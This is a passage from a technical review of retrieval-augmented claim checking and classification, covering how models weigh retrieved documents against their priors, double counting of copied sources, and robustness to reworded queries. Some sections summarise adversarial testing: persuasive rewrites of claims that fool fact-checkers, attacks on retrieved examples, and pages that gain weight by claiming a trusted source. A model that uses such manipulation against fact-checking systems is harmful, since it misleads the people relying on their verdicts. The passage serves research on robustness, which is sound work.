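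One error involved the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model correctly reasoned that the claim was false and marked the sentence as refuting it, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because the program found no supporting passage, it changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

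The most common error was answering "not enough information" when the correct label was "supported" or "refuted". This happened for 34 claims, and the model had complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself gave this answer for 15 of the 33, and the rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

| What happened | Claims |
|---|---|
| **Rules overturned the verdict** | **18** |
| The check on reported statements rejected it | 8 |
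| It contradicted the model's own reasoning | 5 |
| The model had marked no passage the same way | 3 |
| The model declared a conflict without passages on both sides | 2 |
| **The model abstained** | **15** |
| It did not infer that one property rules out another | 5 |
| It did not treat a satirical or fabricated source as a refutation | 4 |
| It did not do a calculation or make a judgement | 4 |
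| It did not resolve an unusual phrase | 2 |

The split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved outputs. The finer categories are less certain because Claude proposed them and no one validated them independently.

Some of the abstentions are defensible. A passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the model didn't treat this as proof that it isn't a horror film. Since a film can be both, abstaining was arguably better justified than the annotators' label. The model's abstention on another claim, which required comparing the claim's percentage with two stated numbers, is harder to defend.

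The check on reported statements did the most damage, partly because the program looks for reporting words without checking what they mean. It applied the check to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb, and to a claim that a county's first coronavirus case "had been declared" by a certain date. Neither claim reports what somebody said, and in both cases the check threw out a correct verdict.

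In total, the rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten went from right to wrong, five went from wrong to right, and nine went from one wrong verdict to another. On AVeriTeC, the number of correct verdicts out of 100 fell from 71 to 65, one fewer than the system would get by always answering "refuted". The rules are also meant to let a reader trace each verdict to a passage.

The model's size doesn't explain the abstentions. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same passages to ten models, and all ten sometimes answered "not enough information" for claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The models did this for 17 to 82 of the 215 claims, and the 9-billion-parameter model did it least. Most of these abstentions came from the models themselves rather than from the rules. But the researchers didn't check whether the evidence in this test was complete, so some of the abstentions may have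 been right.

### The same claims with far more to search

The second test used the same claims but much larger collections. For the two Wikipedia datasets, the system searched 5.4 million pages, and accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER and from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0. The combined results for the two datasets show that the loss did not come from evidence being harder to find, although complete evidence did reach the model for fewer claims (109, down from 127).

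| Claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0 | Right with small collections | Right with all of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 128 claims with marked evidence | 101 | 101 |
| 65 claims labelled "not enough information" | 49 | 14 |

The system did just as well as before on claims with evidence but far worse on claims where it should have abstained. It got 51 of these wrong, answering "supported" or "refuted" in 48 cases.

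The likely reason is that Wikipedia has pages on the subject of nearly every claim. The small collections contained nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 claims, and the system got only one of those wrong. For the other 26, they contained sentences that annotators had marked for a closely related claim, and the system got 15 wrong. A passage on the right subject seems enough to make the model give a verdict, even when the passage doesn't settle the claim. The model that reads the passages seems to make the same mistake here as embedding retrievers do when they treat topic as evidence.

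Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified the 48 verdicts. Some of the verdicts counted as errors may be correct, because Wikipedia may contain evidence that the annotators missed. This probably does not explain most of them, but someone would have to read the passages to be sure.

AVeriTeC accuracy fell further, from 65% to 36%, and the cause is harder to identify because the collections grew to 55 million passages in total at the same time as the evidence changed from annotators' short answers to raw text from web pages. For 60 of the 99 claims that cite web pages, at least one cited page was missing from the collection. Missing pages don't fully explain the drop, because the number of correct verdicts also fell from 26 to 13 on the 39 claims with every cited page available. The model received all the cited pages for only six of those 39 claims, and even then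 nobody knows whether it received the relevant part of each page.

Extra searching recovered little of the loss. In the most carefully controlled run, letting the model generate queries for missing facts added 1 to 4 points. An agent that planned its own searches used about nine times as many model calls as a single search, but scored 54.2% on 714 new Wikipedia claims, compared with 55.7% for the single search.

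The researchers also ran the single search twice with the same settings. With the small collections, 20 of the 293 verdicts (7%) changed even though the model's input was identical. With the large ones, 32 (11%) changed, and the input was identical for all but one claim. Other pairs of runs matched exactly. The researchers suspect that the way the server cached earlier requests caused the changes.

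## Formal models: when one document outweighs the rest

Pavlíček and colleagues could show that the evidence had reached their claim checker, but not how strong a passage must be to change a label. That requires a formal model of how a classifier combines its initial prediction with the retrieved text.

### Bayes' rule as addition

Suppose a claim checker must label a claim "supported" or "refuted". Before reading any documents, it has a prior of 0.9 for "supported", or odds of 9 to 1. It then reads a page of a kind that appears three times as often for false claims as for true ones. Bayes' rule divides the odds by this factor of three, the page's *likelihood ratio*, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

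Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. The *margin* of a label is its log-probability minus that of its strongest rival. With natural logarithms, the margin is measured in nats. It starts at ln 9 = 2.20, and the page reduces it by ln 3 = 1.10, leaving 1.10. A document's *tilt* is the amount it adds to or subtracts from a label's margin. The label flips when the margin drops below zero, so a single page could overturn this label only if its likelihood ratio were above 9.

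### Discounting the prior

Language models don't seem to follow Bayes' rule exactly. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, proposed a rule with one extra number, a:

final margin = (1 + a) × prior margin + tilt

The factor 1 + a is the weight the model gives to its prior. It equals one under Bayes' rule, but Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models solving arithmetic problems.

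In a constructed example, a weight of 0.4 shrinks the claim checker's prior margin from 2.20 to 0.88. The page lowers the margin by another 1.10, to −0.22, which gives "supported" a probability of about 0.45 and flips the label to "refuted". Under Bayes' rule, the same page would have left "supported" at 0.75.

The next table applies the formula to other cases. It gives the likelihood ratio that a page must exceed to flip a label.

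| Prior probability of the label | Weight 1 (Bayes' rule) | Weight 0.65 | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 20 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

Under-specified queries fall in the first row. If a claim could refer to more than one Harbour Bridge, the classifier's margin is close to zero and even a weak page is enough to determine the label. Retrieval therefore helps a lot on such queries, but a misleading page can also do a lot of harm.

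We can also work out the effect on accuracy. Suppose there are two labels and each query comes with one document, which points to the right label 75% of the time. Its likelihood ratio is then 3. Suppose also that the classifier is right as often as its prior implies. Out of 1,000 queries at each level of confidence, it would label this many correctly:

| Prior for its preferred label | No document | With document, weight 1 | With document, weight 0.4 |
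|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 750 | 750 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 900 | 750 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 990 | 990 |

On the evenly balanced queries, the documents repair 375 labels and break 125, which raises accuracy by 25 points. On the queries with a prior of 0.9, the same documents repair 75 labels and break 225. The classifier with a weight of 0.4 follows the document every time on these queries, so its accuracy falls by 15 points to the document's own 75%.

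### How Kawada and Kellis tested the rule

The tests included more than ten million trials on twelve openly available models from four families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The eight kinds of task included arithmetic, word problems, logic, physics and genetics. The models saw each problem with a proposed answer rather than with documents. The proposed answer came either as the output of a tool or in a user message. For 4 × 28 + 15, for instance, a calculator might return 137 when the correct answer is 127.

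Kawada and Kellis first recorded the probability each model assigned to various answers with no proposal in the prompt. They then proposed wrong answers one at a time and measured the margin between the proposed answer and the correct one. Under Bayes' rule, a wrong answer that starts one nat further behind the correct answer should also finish one nat further behind. On arithmetic, it finished only 0.20 to 0.65 nats further behind. Across 51 other combinations of model and task, the figure was between 0.13 and 0.69 nats.

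The weight on the prior depended heavily on the source of the proposal. It was 0.30 to 0.85 when the answer came from a user and 0.00 to 0.44 when it came from a tool. One small model, Gemma 4 E4B, kept 60% of its prior margin after a user's message and none after a tool's output. All nine models also adopted a wrong answer more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is". The prompt contained no evidence that anyone had used a calculator, so a web page could presumably gain influence the same way, by claiming a good source.

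The measured tilts were much larger than the 1.10 in the worked example, with medians from 7 to 36 nats depending on the model and the source. The smallest median was for Llama 3.1 70B when a user proposed the answer. At the median values for that case, the model would keep the correct answer only if it gave that answer about 100,000 times the probability of the proposed one. Even with a weight of one on the prior, the ratio would have to be about 500. So in these tasks, the size of the tilt probably did more to change answers than the discounting of the prior did.

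Large tilts are partly justified when the answer is a number. If a calculator is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 10,000 other numbers, it will almost never give any particular wrong number. Bayes' rule then gives its output a tilt of about 11. With only two labels, the same accuracy justifies a tilt of only 2.2, so the measured tilts can't be carried over to claim checking.

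The rule also predicts that a model will adopt a wrong answer more readily if it already finds that answer plausible. To test this, Kawada and Kellis identified each model's most frequent wrong answer to a problem and compared it with similar wrong answers that the model had not given. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own typical error 65% of the time and the others 6% of the time. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models adopted theirs 99% of the time and the others roughly 65% of the time. *ClashEval*, which tested models with altered documents, found a related pattern in which models adopted the document's answer more often when they were less confident in their own. For a classifier, the riskiest document is probably one that supports a mistake the model already tends to make, such as confusing bar glasses with everyday glasses in Gupta and colleagues' product data.

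The arithmetic results also showed the switch from help to harm seen in the constructed table. A proposed answer that was only slightly wrong raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems that models almost never solved alone. The same kind of proposal lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems they usually solved, and from 100% to 40.8% on problems they always solved. Eight of the nine models each had a single threshold of unaided accuracy, between 16% and 47%, above which such proposals did harm. The help on hard problems may be specific to numerical answers, because a label usually can't be nearly right.

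Kawada and Kellis also derived how reliable a source must be before it is worth consulting. Let G be the classifier's accuracy alone, P₊ its accuracy when the source is right, and P₋ its accuracy when the source is wrong. Consulting the source raises accuracy if the source is right more often than

(G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

Suppose a classifier is right 70% of the time without retrieval, 95% with a correct document and 25% with a wrong one. Retrieval improves its accuracy if more than 64% of the retrieved documents are correct. If the classifier were right 90% of the time without retrieval and the other two figures stayed the same, the threshold would be 93%. Neither always retrieving nor never retrieving can therefore be best for every query.

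For the arithmetic models, though, always consulting the source was better than never consulting it. When the source was right 80% of the time and the problems were of intermediate difficulty, always consulting was an estimated 9.5 points less accurate, at most, than consulting only when it helped, while never consulting was 18 to 35 points less accurate.

### Several documents at once

If documents are independent given the label, their log-likelihood ratios add under Bayes' rule. Suppose "supported" and "refuted" are equally likely at first, three pages each favor "supported" with a log-likelihood ratio of 0.8, and one page favors "refuted" with a ratio of 3.0. The sum is 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6, so the predicted label is "refuted" with a probability of 0.65, even though a vote among the pages would go three to one for "supported".

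One page can justifiably outweigh the rest. A tilt of 3.0 is a likelihood ratio of 20, and an official correction may deserve to outweigh three casual mentions. But the extra weight is a mistake if it comes from confident wording. Equal votes, as in Broder and colleagues' system, would limit such a page's influence. Some newer remedies also use votes, or use graphs of which pages contradict each other.

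Under Kawada and Kellis's rule, the order of the documents also matters, because the model discounts the margin from earlier documents each time it adds a new one. With a weight of 0.4, the four pages above give a final margin of −2.5 if the contradicting page comes last. If it comes first, the margin is +1.06 and the label stays "supported".

They tested this with two messages in both orders, using 300 arithmetic problems per model. The later message had more influence in all nine models, but by less than the rule predicts, so the example with four pages probably exaggerates the effect. When the two messages agreed, the second also added less than the first. No test covered ten long documents in one prompt, the usual situation for a retrieval-augmented classifier.

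### Counting one source several times

Adding tilts is correct only if each document provides independent evidence. Suppose three sites have copied the same contradicting page, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. Under Bayes' rule, the extra copies add nothing, so a prior of 0.9 for "supported" falls to 0.75, just as it would with one copy. A classifier that counts every copy subtracts 3.30 from a margin of 2.20, which lowers the probability to 0.25 and flips the label even though the classifier gives its prior full weight.

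The reports alone may not reveal whether they are copies. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule based only on the reports and their accuracy can be correct both for copies and for independent reports. For example, when two reports that are each right 65% of the time agree on an answer with a prior of 0.5, the answer's probability is 0.65 if the second report copies the first and about 0.78 if they are independent. A fixed rule receives the same input in both cases and gives the same output, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

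In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) measured how much models overcount. They generated 2,976 small problems, each about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Two sources gave three reports each, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The reports from one source ranged from independent (dependence 0) to always identical (dependence 1). The prompt stated all of these probabilities, so a program could calculate the exact answer for comparison.

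The table gives the weight of three agreeing reports from the same source, where one independent report counts as 1.

| Dependence between the reports | Correct weight | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Haiku treated three identical reports almost like three independent ones. Two open models did worse when the reports were fully dependent, with weights of 3.4 (Qwen2.5 32B) and 5.5 (Gemma 3 27B). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability on all but one or two of the 2,976 problems. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and often repeated the prior.

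Stronger models can evidently do this calculation when the prompt includes the numbers, but search results don't show how much two pages depend on each other. In a follow-up on 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact dependence with verbal descriptions. Opus came within 0.001 of the full-information answer on 319 problems, and Sol did so on 435. A different answer is not necessarily an error, since the models no longer had all the information needed to calculate the original one.

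The value of an instruction to count each source only once depended on the model. When the reports were independent, the instruction made Opus and Sol worse because they followed it and discarded good evidence. Their mean squared distance from the exact probability rose from almost zero to 0.044. The instruction raised Haiku's error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and lowered it by the same amount when they were identical.

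### How the division into passages changes the weight

Retrieval systems often cut a page into passages, and a model may then treat each passage as a separate piece of evidence. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested this using disputed claims and questions with real documents on both sides. The prompt presented the same 160 words from a single document, in the same order, as either one record or four.

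Splitting the text made four small open models 10 to 33 percentage points more likely to choose the side it supported. When Liu and colleagues instead merged 160 words from four different sources into one record, the text's influence fell by 9 to 32 points.

Some of this effect came from the formatting. Four records need more headers and labels than one, which added 43 to 63 tokens to the prompt in the main test. In a stricter version, both prompts had six slots and the same length, and differed only in how many slots held the text. The effects of splitting and merging kept their direction in all 16 comparisons but shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, and four of the 16 confidence intervals included zero.

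The direction was less consistent with invented product reviews, where four texts in different genres restated the same three facts. Presenting them as four records instead of one raised their influence by 10 to 27 points in three models but lowered it by 4 points in Mistral 7B. The order of the records also had large effects. A designer who cuts long pages into passages therefore changes how much each page counts, and can't be sure of the direction without testing the model.

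Exact copies also had a strong effect. Four copies of one text moved the probability of the side it supported by 9 to 52 points across six small models. However, Kawada and Kellis found that an exact repeat of a tool's answer added little in most of their models. The results may differ because a repeated one-line answer is easier to recognise as a copy than a repeated passage, but the tests also used different tasks and mostly different models.

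### Recognising the same source without using the fact

Documents with different wording can come from the same source. In medicine, one clinical trial often leads to several papers. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat such papers as independent. In one example, about the migraine drug erenumab, the model first receives the main report of a trial called STRIVE. It may then receive a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

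When asked which of the two new papers came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten calls for each of three such examples. But in separate calls, when it assessed the evidence for the claim after receiving the second STRIVE paper or its equivalent, it wrongly marked that paper as independent confirmation in all five calls for each example. It did recognise exact repeats in all 45 calls across nine examples.

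In two further examples, GPT-5.5 marked a paper from the same trial as independent in four of five calls. It no longer made this error when the prompt showed the trial identifiers and told it to combine the evidence by trial. The same instruction didn't help Qwen3 4B or Gemma 3 4B. These results show that the error occurs but not how common it is, because there are only five examples of this kind and repeated calls mostly measure consistency. The error is also in a statement about independence, so the final verdict on the claim could still be correct.

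Pages by unrelated authors may not be independent either, because the same retriever chose them. Suppose it matches "Harbour Bridge" to Auckland's bridge and returns five accurate pages about it. The pages are five sources on when that bridge opened, but they all depend on a single match between the query and a bridge. A classifier that adds up their tilts counts that match five times. This follows from the arithmetic, but none of these experiments tested it.

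### Rejecting an answer and adopting it anyway

Kawada and Kellis's experiments also show the mismatch between recognising a problem and acting on it. Their clearest case uses logic puzzles in which the task is to find values that satisfy every condition in a list. One condition might be "A is true or B is false or C is true". Finding a solution is hard, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the list.

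The twelve models adopted invalid proposals in 93% to 100% of trials. When Kawada and Kellis asked them to check the same proposals and let them write out their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90%. But when solving the puzzle, each model adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals it had rejected as a checker. Qwen3 32B adopted every invalid proposal when solving the puzzle, even though it rejected all of them as a checker.

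Pavlíček and colleagues' claim checker similarly gave a verdict on the Labor Day claim that contradicted its reasoning. If classifiers often do this, asking a model whether a document is reliable may do little to stop an unreliable document from changing the label.

The gap may be smaller in classification. The puzzles are so hard that a model which rejects a proposal may have nothing better to offer, whereas a classifier already has a short list of alternatives. Writing out the reasoning also mattered. When the models had to check a whole proposal and answer in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. In the physics and biology tasks, the models could write up to 4,096 tokens before answering, but ten of them wrote a median of 33 or fewer. Gemma 4 31B wrote more, and the rate at which it adopted wrong answers fell from 45% in the shortest third of its responses to 21% in the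 longest third.

The gap also varied with the task. In a genetics task, Gemma 4 31B substituted its own solution for 80% of the answers it rejected, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 1%.

### Where the proposed answer takes over

Kawada and Kellis then intervened inside the networks to find out when a proposed answer starts to determine the model's final answer. A language model processes its input in layers and keeps a set of numbers, its internal state, for each token at each layer. The researchers ran the same problem with two different proposed answers and copied parts of the state from one run into the other. If copying a part changes the final answer, that part influences the answer.

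In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the state at the proposed answer's position had the most influence. In later layers, the state at the position where the model writes its answer had more. The change happened at layer 25 of 32, about 79% of the way through the network, and at 81% in Qwen3 8B. The Llama figures come from 108 arithmetic problems, chosen because the proposed answer affected the model's behaviour.

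A second intervention blocked later tokens from attending to the proposed answer in layers 20 to 28. This shifted the log-probability of Llama's typical wrong answer by 1.43 nats, returning it close to its level without a proposal. Blocking random tokens shifted it by only 0.005 nats. The proposal mainly raised the rank of the answer it proposed and did little to lower that of the correct one, which fits a rule in which a document adds a tilt to the label it supports.

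Adoption also depended on whether the number looked like an answer to the problem. When the prompt attributed the same number to an unrelated problem, Llama's adoption rate fell from 86% to 33%. That 33% may include answers Llama would have given without seeing the number.

One experiment studied checking through the last digit of the proposed answer. For 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, a model can reject 138 from the last digit alone, but not 137. A simple test on the internal states identified whether a wrong answer had the right last digit with 84% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B and 75% in Gemma 4 E4B. Pushing the states in the direction that encodes this information raised Gemma's adoption rate from 37% to 53% but left Llama's unchanged. Llama's internal states contain the information, but that information has little or no influence on the answer.

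The text a model generates about its answer afterwards can also be misleading. Kawada and Kellis altered Llama's internal state on 60 problems so that it no longer adopted the proposed answer. When prompted to judge the proposal before answering, the model labeled it correct on 58 problems, both with and without the alteration. When prompted after answering, it labeled all 60 proposals incorrect with the alteration and 31 without it. A classifier's explanation of a changed label may likewise be based on the new label and reveal little about what caused the change.

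### From one-line answers to web pages

No experiment here measured the weight on the prior in a classifier that reads retrieved pages. The figures of 0.20 to 0.65 come from one-line proposals, and the weight depends on the task as well as the model. In Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on the logic puzzles. Measuring it also requires access to the model's probabilities, and the largest models in the study had 70 billion parameters. The near-exact results for Opus and Sol suggest that stronger models can give a prior its full weight, at least when the prompt states it as a number. They don't show whether these models do the same with their own unstated leanings.

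The rule assumes that a document affects only one label. This was only roughly true even for one-line proposals, where the proposed answer received 31% to 60% of the total tilt and other answers received the rest. A long web page can support one part of a claim, contradict another and make the whole topic seem uncertain, so it could easily favour "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" at once.

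With a large label set, a document's likelihood ratio also depends on how its source's errors are spread across the labels. Suppose a source names one of 351 product categories and is right 90% of the time. If its errors fall evenly on the other 350 labels, the likelihood ratio in favour of the named category is 9 × 350 = 3,150. Real errors tend to fall on similar categories. If the source's errors always swap the same two categories, the ratio between those two is only 9. A model that treats the document as near-conclusive would therefore be overconfident when categories are hard to tell apart.

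Discounting the prior can also lower confidence when there are many labels. Suppose a classifier with 100 labels gives the right one a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest evenly. The right label is then 99 times as probable as any other. A weight of 0.4 would reduce this ratio to about 6 and the label's probability to 6%, before the document's tilt has any effect. The label would still rank first, but a system that sends low-confidence cases to a person would send this one. Kawada and Kellis describe their rule as only approximate for the full set of answers, so real models may behave differently.

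## Experiments that reword the query

Kawada and Kellis's rule starts with a document already in the input. In a working system, the query's wording determines which documents are retrieved, so rewording a query can change its label by two routes. On the *direct route*, the classifier responds differently to the new wording itself. On the *retrieval route*, the retriever matches the new wording to different documents.

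Suppose the Sydney newspaper had written "Traffic first crossed the Harbour Bridge in 1932" instead of "The Harbour Bridge opened in 1932". BM25 would search for "traffic" and "crossed", and might return the toll page rather than a page about the opening. The classifier could then abstain, even though the two sentences mean much the same.

To separate the routes, an experimenter saves the documents retrieved for each wording and runs the classifier on all four combinations. Here is an invented example, with accuracy in percent:

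| | Documents for the original query | Documents for the reworded query |
|---|---|---|
| Original query | 80 | 74 |
| Reworded query | 78 | 70 |

Changing both the query and the documents lowers accuracy by 10 points, from 80 to 70. If we change the query first, accuracy falls to 78, and the new documents then lower it by another 8 points. Measured in this order, the query's direct effect is a loss of 2 points, and its effect through retrieval is a loss of 8.

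If we change the documents first, accuracy falls from 80 to 74 and then to 70, so retrieval accounts for 6 points of the drop and the direct route for 4. The split depends on the order because the new wording does more harm when the documents are worse. Averaging the two orders gives 3 points for retrieval and 7 for the direct route, but all four figures are more informative.

### How much each route contributes

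In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this comparison on a task close to classification. They asked Atlas, a small model that reads 20 retrieved passages, for the same fact in several wordings. For example, Atlas had to complete both "Anne Redpath passed away in" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in" by choosing from a fixed list of places.

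Atlas gave the same answer to two wordings of a fact 74% of the time when it retrieved passages separately for each wording, and 79% of the time when it used one wording's passages for all of them. Keeping the passages the same removed only about a fifth of the disagreement (5 points out of 26), so most of it came directly from the change in wording rather than from differences in the retrieved passages.

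Without any passages, Atlas's answers matched only 60% of the time. Its designers didn't train it to answer without passages, but similar models without retrieval scored 58% to 60%. Retrieval made the answers more stable overall, even though rewording a query could also change which passages were retrieved. The passages had to be relevant. When Hagström and colleagues gave every wording the same passages about a different subject, agreement was 61%.

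Retrieval accounted for more of the disagreement in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a study of open-ended question answering. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered paraphrased questions using five Wikipedia passages, and a second language model judged whether the answers matched. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the answers agreed 77.8% of the time when each paraphrase had its own search and 88.5% when all paraphrases used the same passages. Using the same passages therefore removed about half of the disagreement on TriviaQA, and between 25% and 42% on five other datasets.

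The TriviaQA searches returned quite different passages for different wordings. The average overlap between two lists, measured as the number of passages on both divided by the number on at least one, was 32.5%. At that level, two lists of five share about half their passages. TriviaQA had the second-lowest overlap of the six datasets but the highest agreement between answers. Many pages contain the same quiz fact, so changing the retrieved documents doesn't necessarily change the answer.

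Neither study changed the documents while keeping the wording fixed, so we can't tell how much these shares depend on the order. In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) did test every combination of rewording and document change, using questions about finance, economics and policy. They found that changes to the documents did more harm than changes to the question, regardless of model size.

However, most of their changed documents were edited versions of the correct passage, not the pages that the reworded question would have retrieved. One edit removed the answer, which is a much more severe change than a typo in the question. Their grid therefore measures how models perform under two kinds of damage, but doesn't show how much rewording a question hurts performance by changing which documents are retrieved.

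Tests on models without documents also don't reliably predict how rewording a question will affect models that have them. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), the same changes to a question had different effects depending on whether the model had no documents or only correct ones. Adding ambiguity lowered performance in both settings, so even a perfect retriever doesn't fully make up for an unclear question.

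### Persuasive rewording of claims

The changes so far were neutral, but people who spread false claims choose their words for effect. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) told a language model to rewrite true and false claims in 15 persuasive styles without changing the facts. They measured the effects on the verdict and on retrieval separately.

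When testing the verdict, the researchers gave the classifier the correct evidence regardless of how the claim was worded. The classifier had to answer "true" or "false". The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa, fine-tuned for this task, on FEVER and on FEVEROUS, a related dataset with longer claims and evidence from tables.

| Wording of the claim | FEVER | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 89.4% |
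| Neutral paraphrase | 91.2% | 88.2% |
| Persuasive style chosen at random | 76.4% | 72.6% |

Persuasive rewording lowered scores by 17.9 points on FEVER and 16.8 on FEVEROUS, while a neutral paraphrase by the same language model lowered them by 3.1 and 1.2. Two fine-tuned language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters lost between 8.5 and 15.4 points. The researchers did not test larger classifiers.

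Most of the new errors were true claims that the classifier now called false. With evidence, RoBERTa changed its label to "false" for 39% of the true FEVER claims it had labelled correctly, and to "true" for only 7% of the false ones. Without evidence, the figures were 22% and 31%. Evidence therefore made the classifier much less likely to accept a false claim written in persuasive language, but more likely to reject a true one.

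The missing third label may explain part of this. A true claim with emotive additions no longer matches the evidence closely, and a classifier with only two labels may treat "not clearly supported" as "false". If the classifier could also choose "not enough information", it would probably abstain in some of these cases instead of reversing its prediction.

Leite and colleagues measured recall as the share of the evidence that the retriever finds in its top five Wikipedia pages. Persuasive rewording lowered BM25's recall by 17.4 points on FEVER and 15.9 on FEVEROUS. Contriever's recall fell less, by 8.0 and 12.1 points, probably because it depends less on words shared by the query and the page.

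The styles also differed in how much they affected retrieval and classification. Rewrites that made a claim vaguer harmed both the most, lowering recall by an average of 54 points for BM25 and 44 for Contriever. Another style ranked second for getting false claims accepted despite correct evidence, with a success rate of 17.3%, but it lowered recall by only 6 points for BM25 and 2 for Contriever. It kept most of the claim's words, so the retriever could still find the right page.

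The study did not test the classifier on reworded claims together with the pages retrieved for them, so the total damage from rewording is unknown. Adding the loss in recall to the loss in accuracy would not give this total, because a missing page causes an error only if the classifier would have used that page correctly, and some claims have evidence on several pages.

### Retrievers that barely change

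Some newer retrievers are much less sensitive to wording. In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026) tested four embedding models on BRIGHT, a set of 1,398 queries that are hard to match to the right documents without reasoning. They paraphrased the queries, replaced one to three words with synonyms, or inserted one or two unrelated words.

Scores are NDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100. GTE-Qwen2 scored 23.3 on the original queries, 24.5 with synonyms and 24.3 with inserted words. BGE, a much smaller model, kept 98% to 99% of its score. E5-Mistral's score dropped from 17.9 to 16.9 when the queries contained unrelated words.

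ReasonIR, which was trained specifically for queries that need reasoning, was the exception. Its score fell from 24.1 to 18.7 with synonyms and to 19.8 with inserted words. It scored higher than GTE-Qwen2 on the original queries but well below it on the reworded ones. Abdallah and colleagues suspect that training on carefully structured queries made ReasonIR sensitive to unusual wording. Automatic synonyms sometimes change a query's meaning, but this can't easily explain ReasonIR's loss, since the same kind of change didn't hurt GTE-Qwen2.

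Across the four models, paraphrasing the query did less harm than replacing or inserting single words. A paraphrase is still natural text like the retrievers' training data, unlike a query with a stray word or an odd synonym.

These results may not carry over to short queries. The average BRIGHT query has between about 90 and 820 tokens, depending on the task, so changing up to three words leaves most of it intact. In Orcas-I, the same change could replace a whole query. The retriever could also return different documents without its score changing, and those documents could change a classifier's label.

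### Nine changes to product descriptions

Gupta and colleagues tested a complete classifier on reworded queries. They changed the Flipkart product descriptions in nine ways and compared their confusion-aware system, which retrieves candidate labels, with two small models fine-tuned without retrieval. The table shows the change in macro-F1 points at the finest level of the 351 categories.

| Change to the description | System with retrieval | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
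|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard errors | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Spelling errors | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Swapped words | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Deleted words | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| Inserted words that fit the context | −4 | −5 | −19 |
| Replaced words that fit the context | −7 | −11 | −29 |
| Translation into German and back | −2 | −11 | −22 |
| Several light errors combined | −3 | −5 | −9.5 |
| Shortening to 4–8 tokens | −18 | −43 | −57 |
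| **Reported average** | **−5.0** | **−9.0** | **−17.0** |

The system with retrieval lost the least on average. Shortening accounts for about half of RoBERTa's total loss, and without it the average losses would be roughly 3, 5 and 12 points.

The retrieval system lost less accuracy than RoBERTa when the descriptions were changed, but RoBERTa still scored slightly higher on average after the changes, 72.7 to 71.7, because it had started at 81.7 and the retrieval system at 76.7. The retrieval system had a clear lead only on the shortened descriptions, where it scored about 59, compared with 39 for RoBERTa and 23 for ModernBERT. As in the QUILL experiments, retrieval seems most useful when the query contains little information.

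Retrieval may not explain the smaller losses. The system used a language model with 32 billion parameters, far more than RoBERTa or ModernBERT, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test that model without retrieval on the changed descriptions. The system also retrieved labels from a fixed list, so it couldn't retrieve a misleading web page. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that retrieval must make a classifier more sensitive to wording.

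An older experiment with retrieved examples had already given some evidence of this. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 eight labelled examples along with each text to classify. They either picked the examples at random or retrieved the ones most similar to the text. Then they attacked either the text or the examples and measured what share of the original accuracy was lost.

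When they attacked the text, this share was 4.87 points lower with the best retriever than with random examples. They reported it was about 2 points higher with retrieval when they attacked the examples instead. Similar examples seem to help the model interpret a garbled text, but may also make it rely more on the examples, including bad ones.

The second finding is less certain than the first. Retrieval made the model 4 to 7 points more vulnerable to one of the three attacks on the examples, slightly more vulnerable to another, and 3 to 7 points less vulnerable to the third.

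### When the changed label is right

All these counts assume that rewording a query doesn't change its correct label. If a rewrite changes what a claim asserts, a different verdict may be correct. Cen, Wang and colleagues showed in *AtomEval* (2026) that such changes in meaning can account for nearly all the apparent errors in an experiment.

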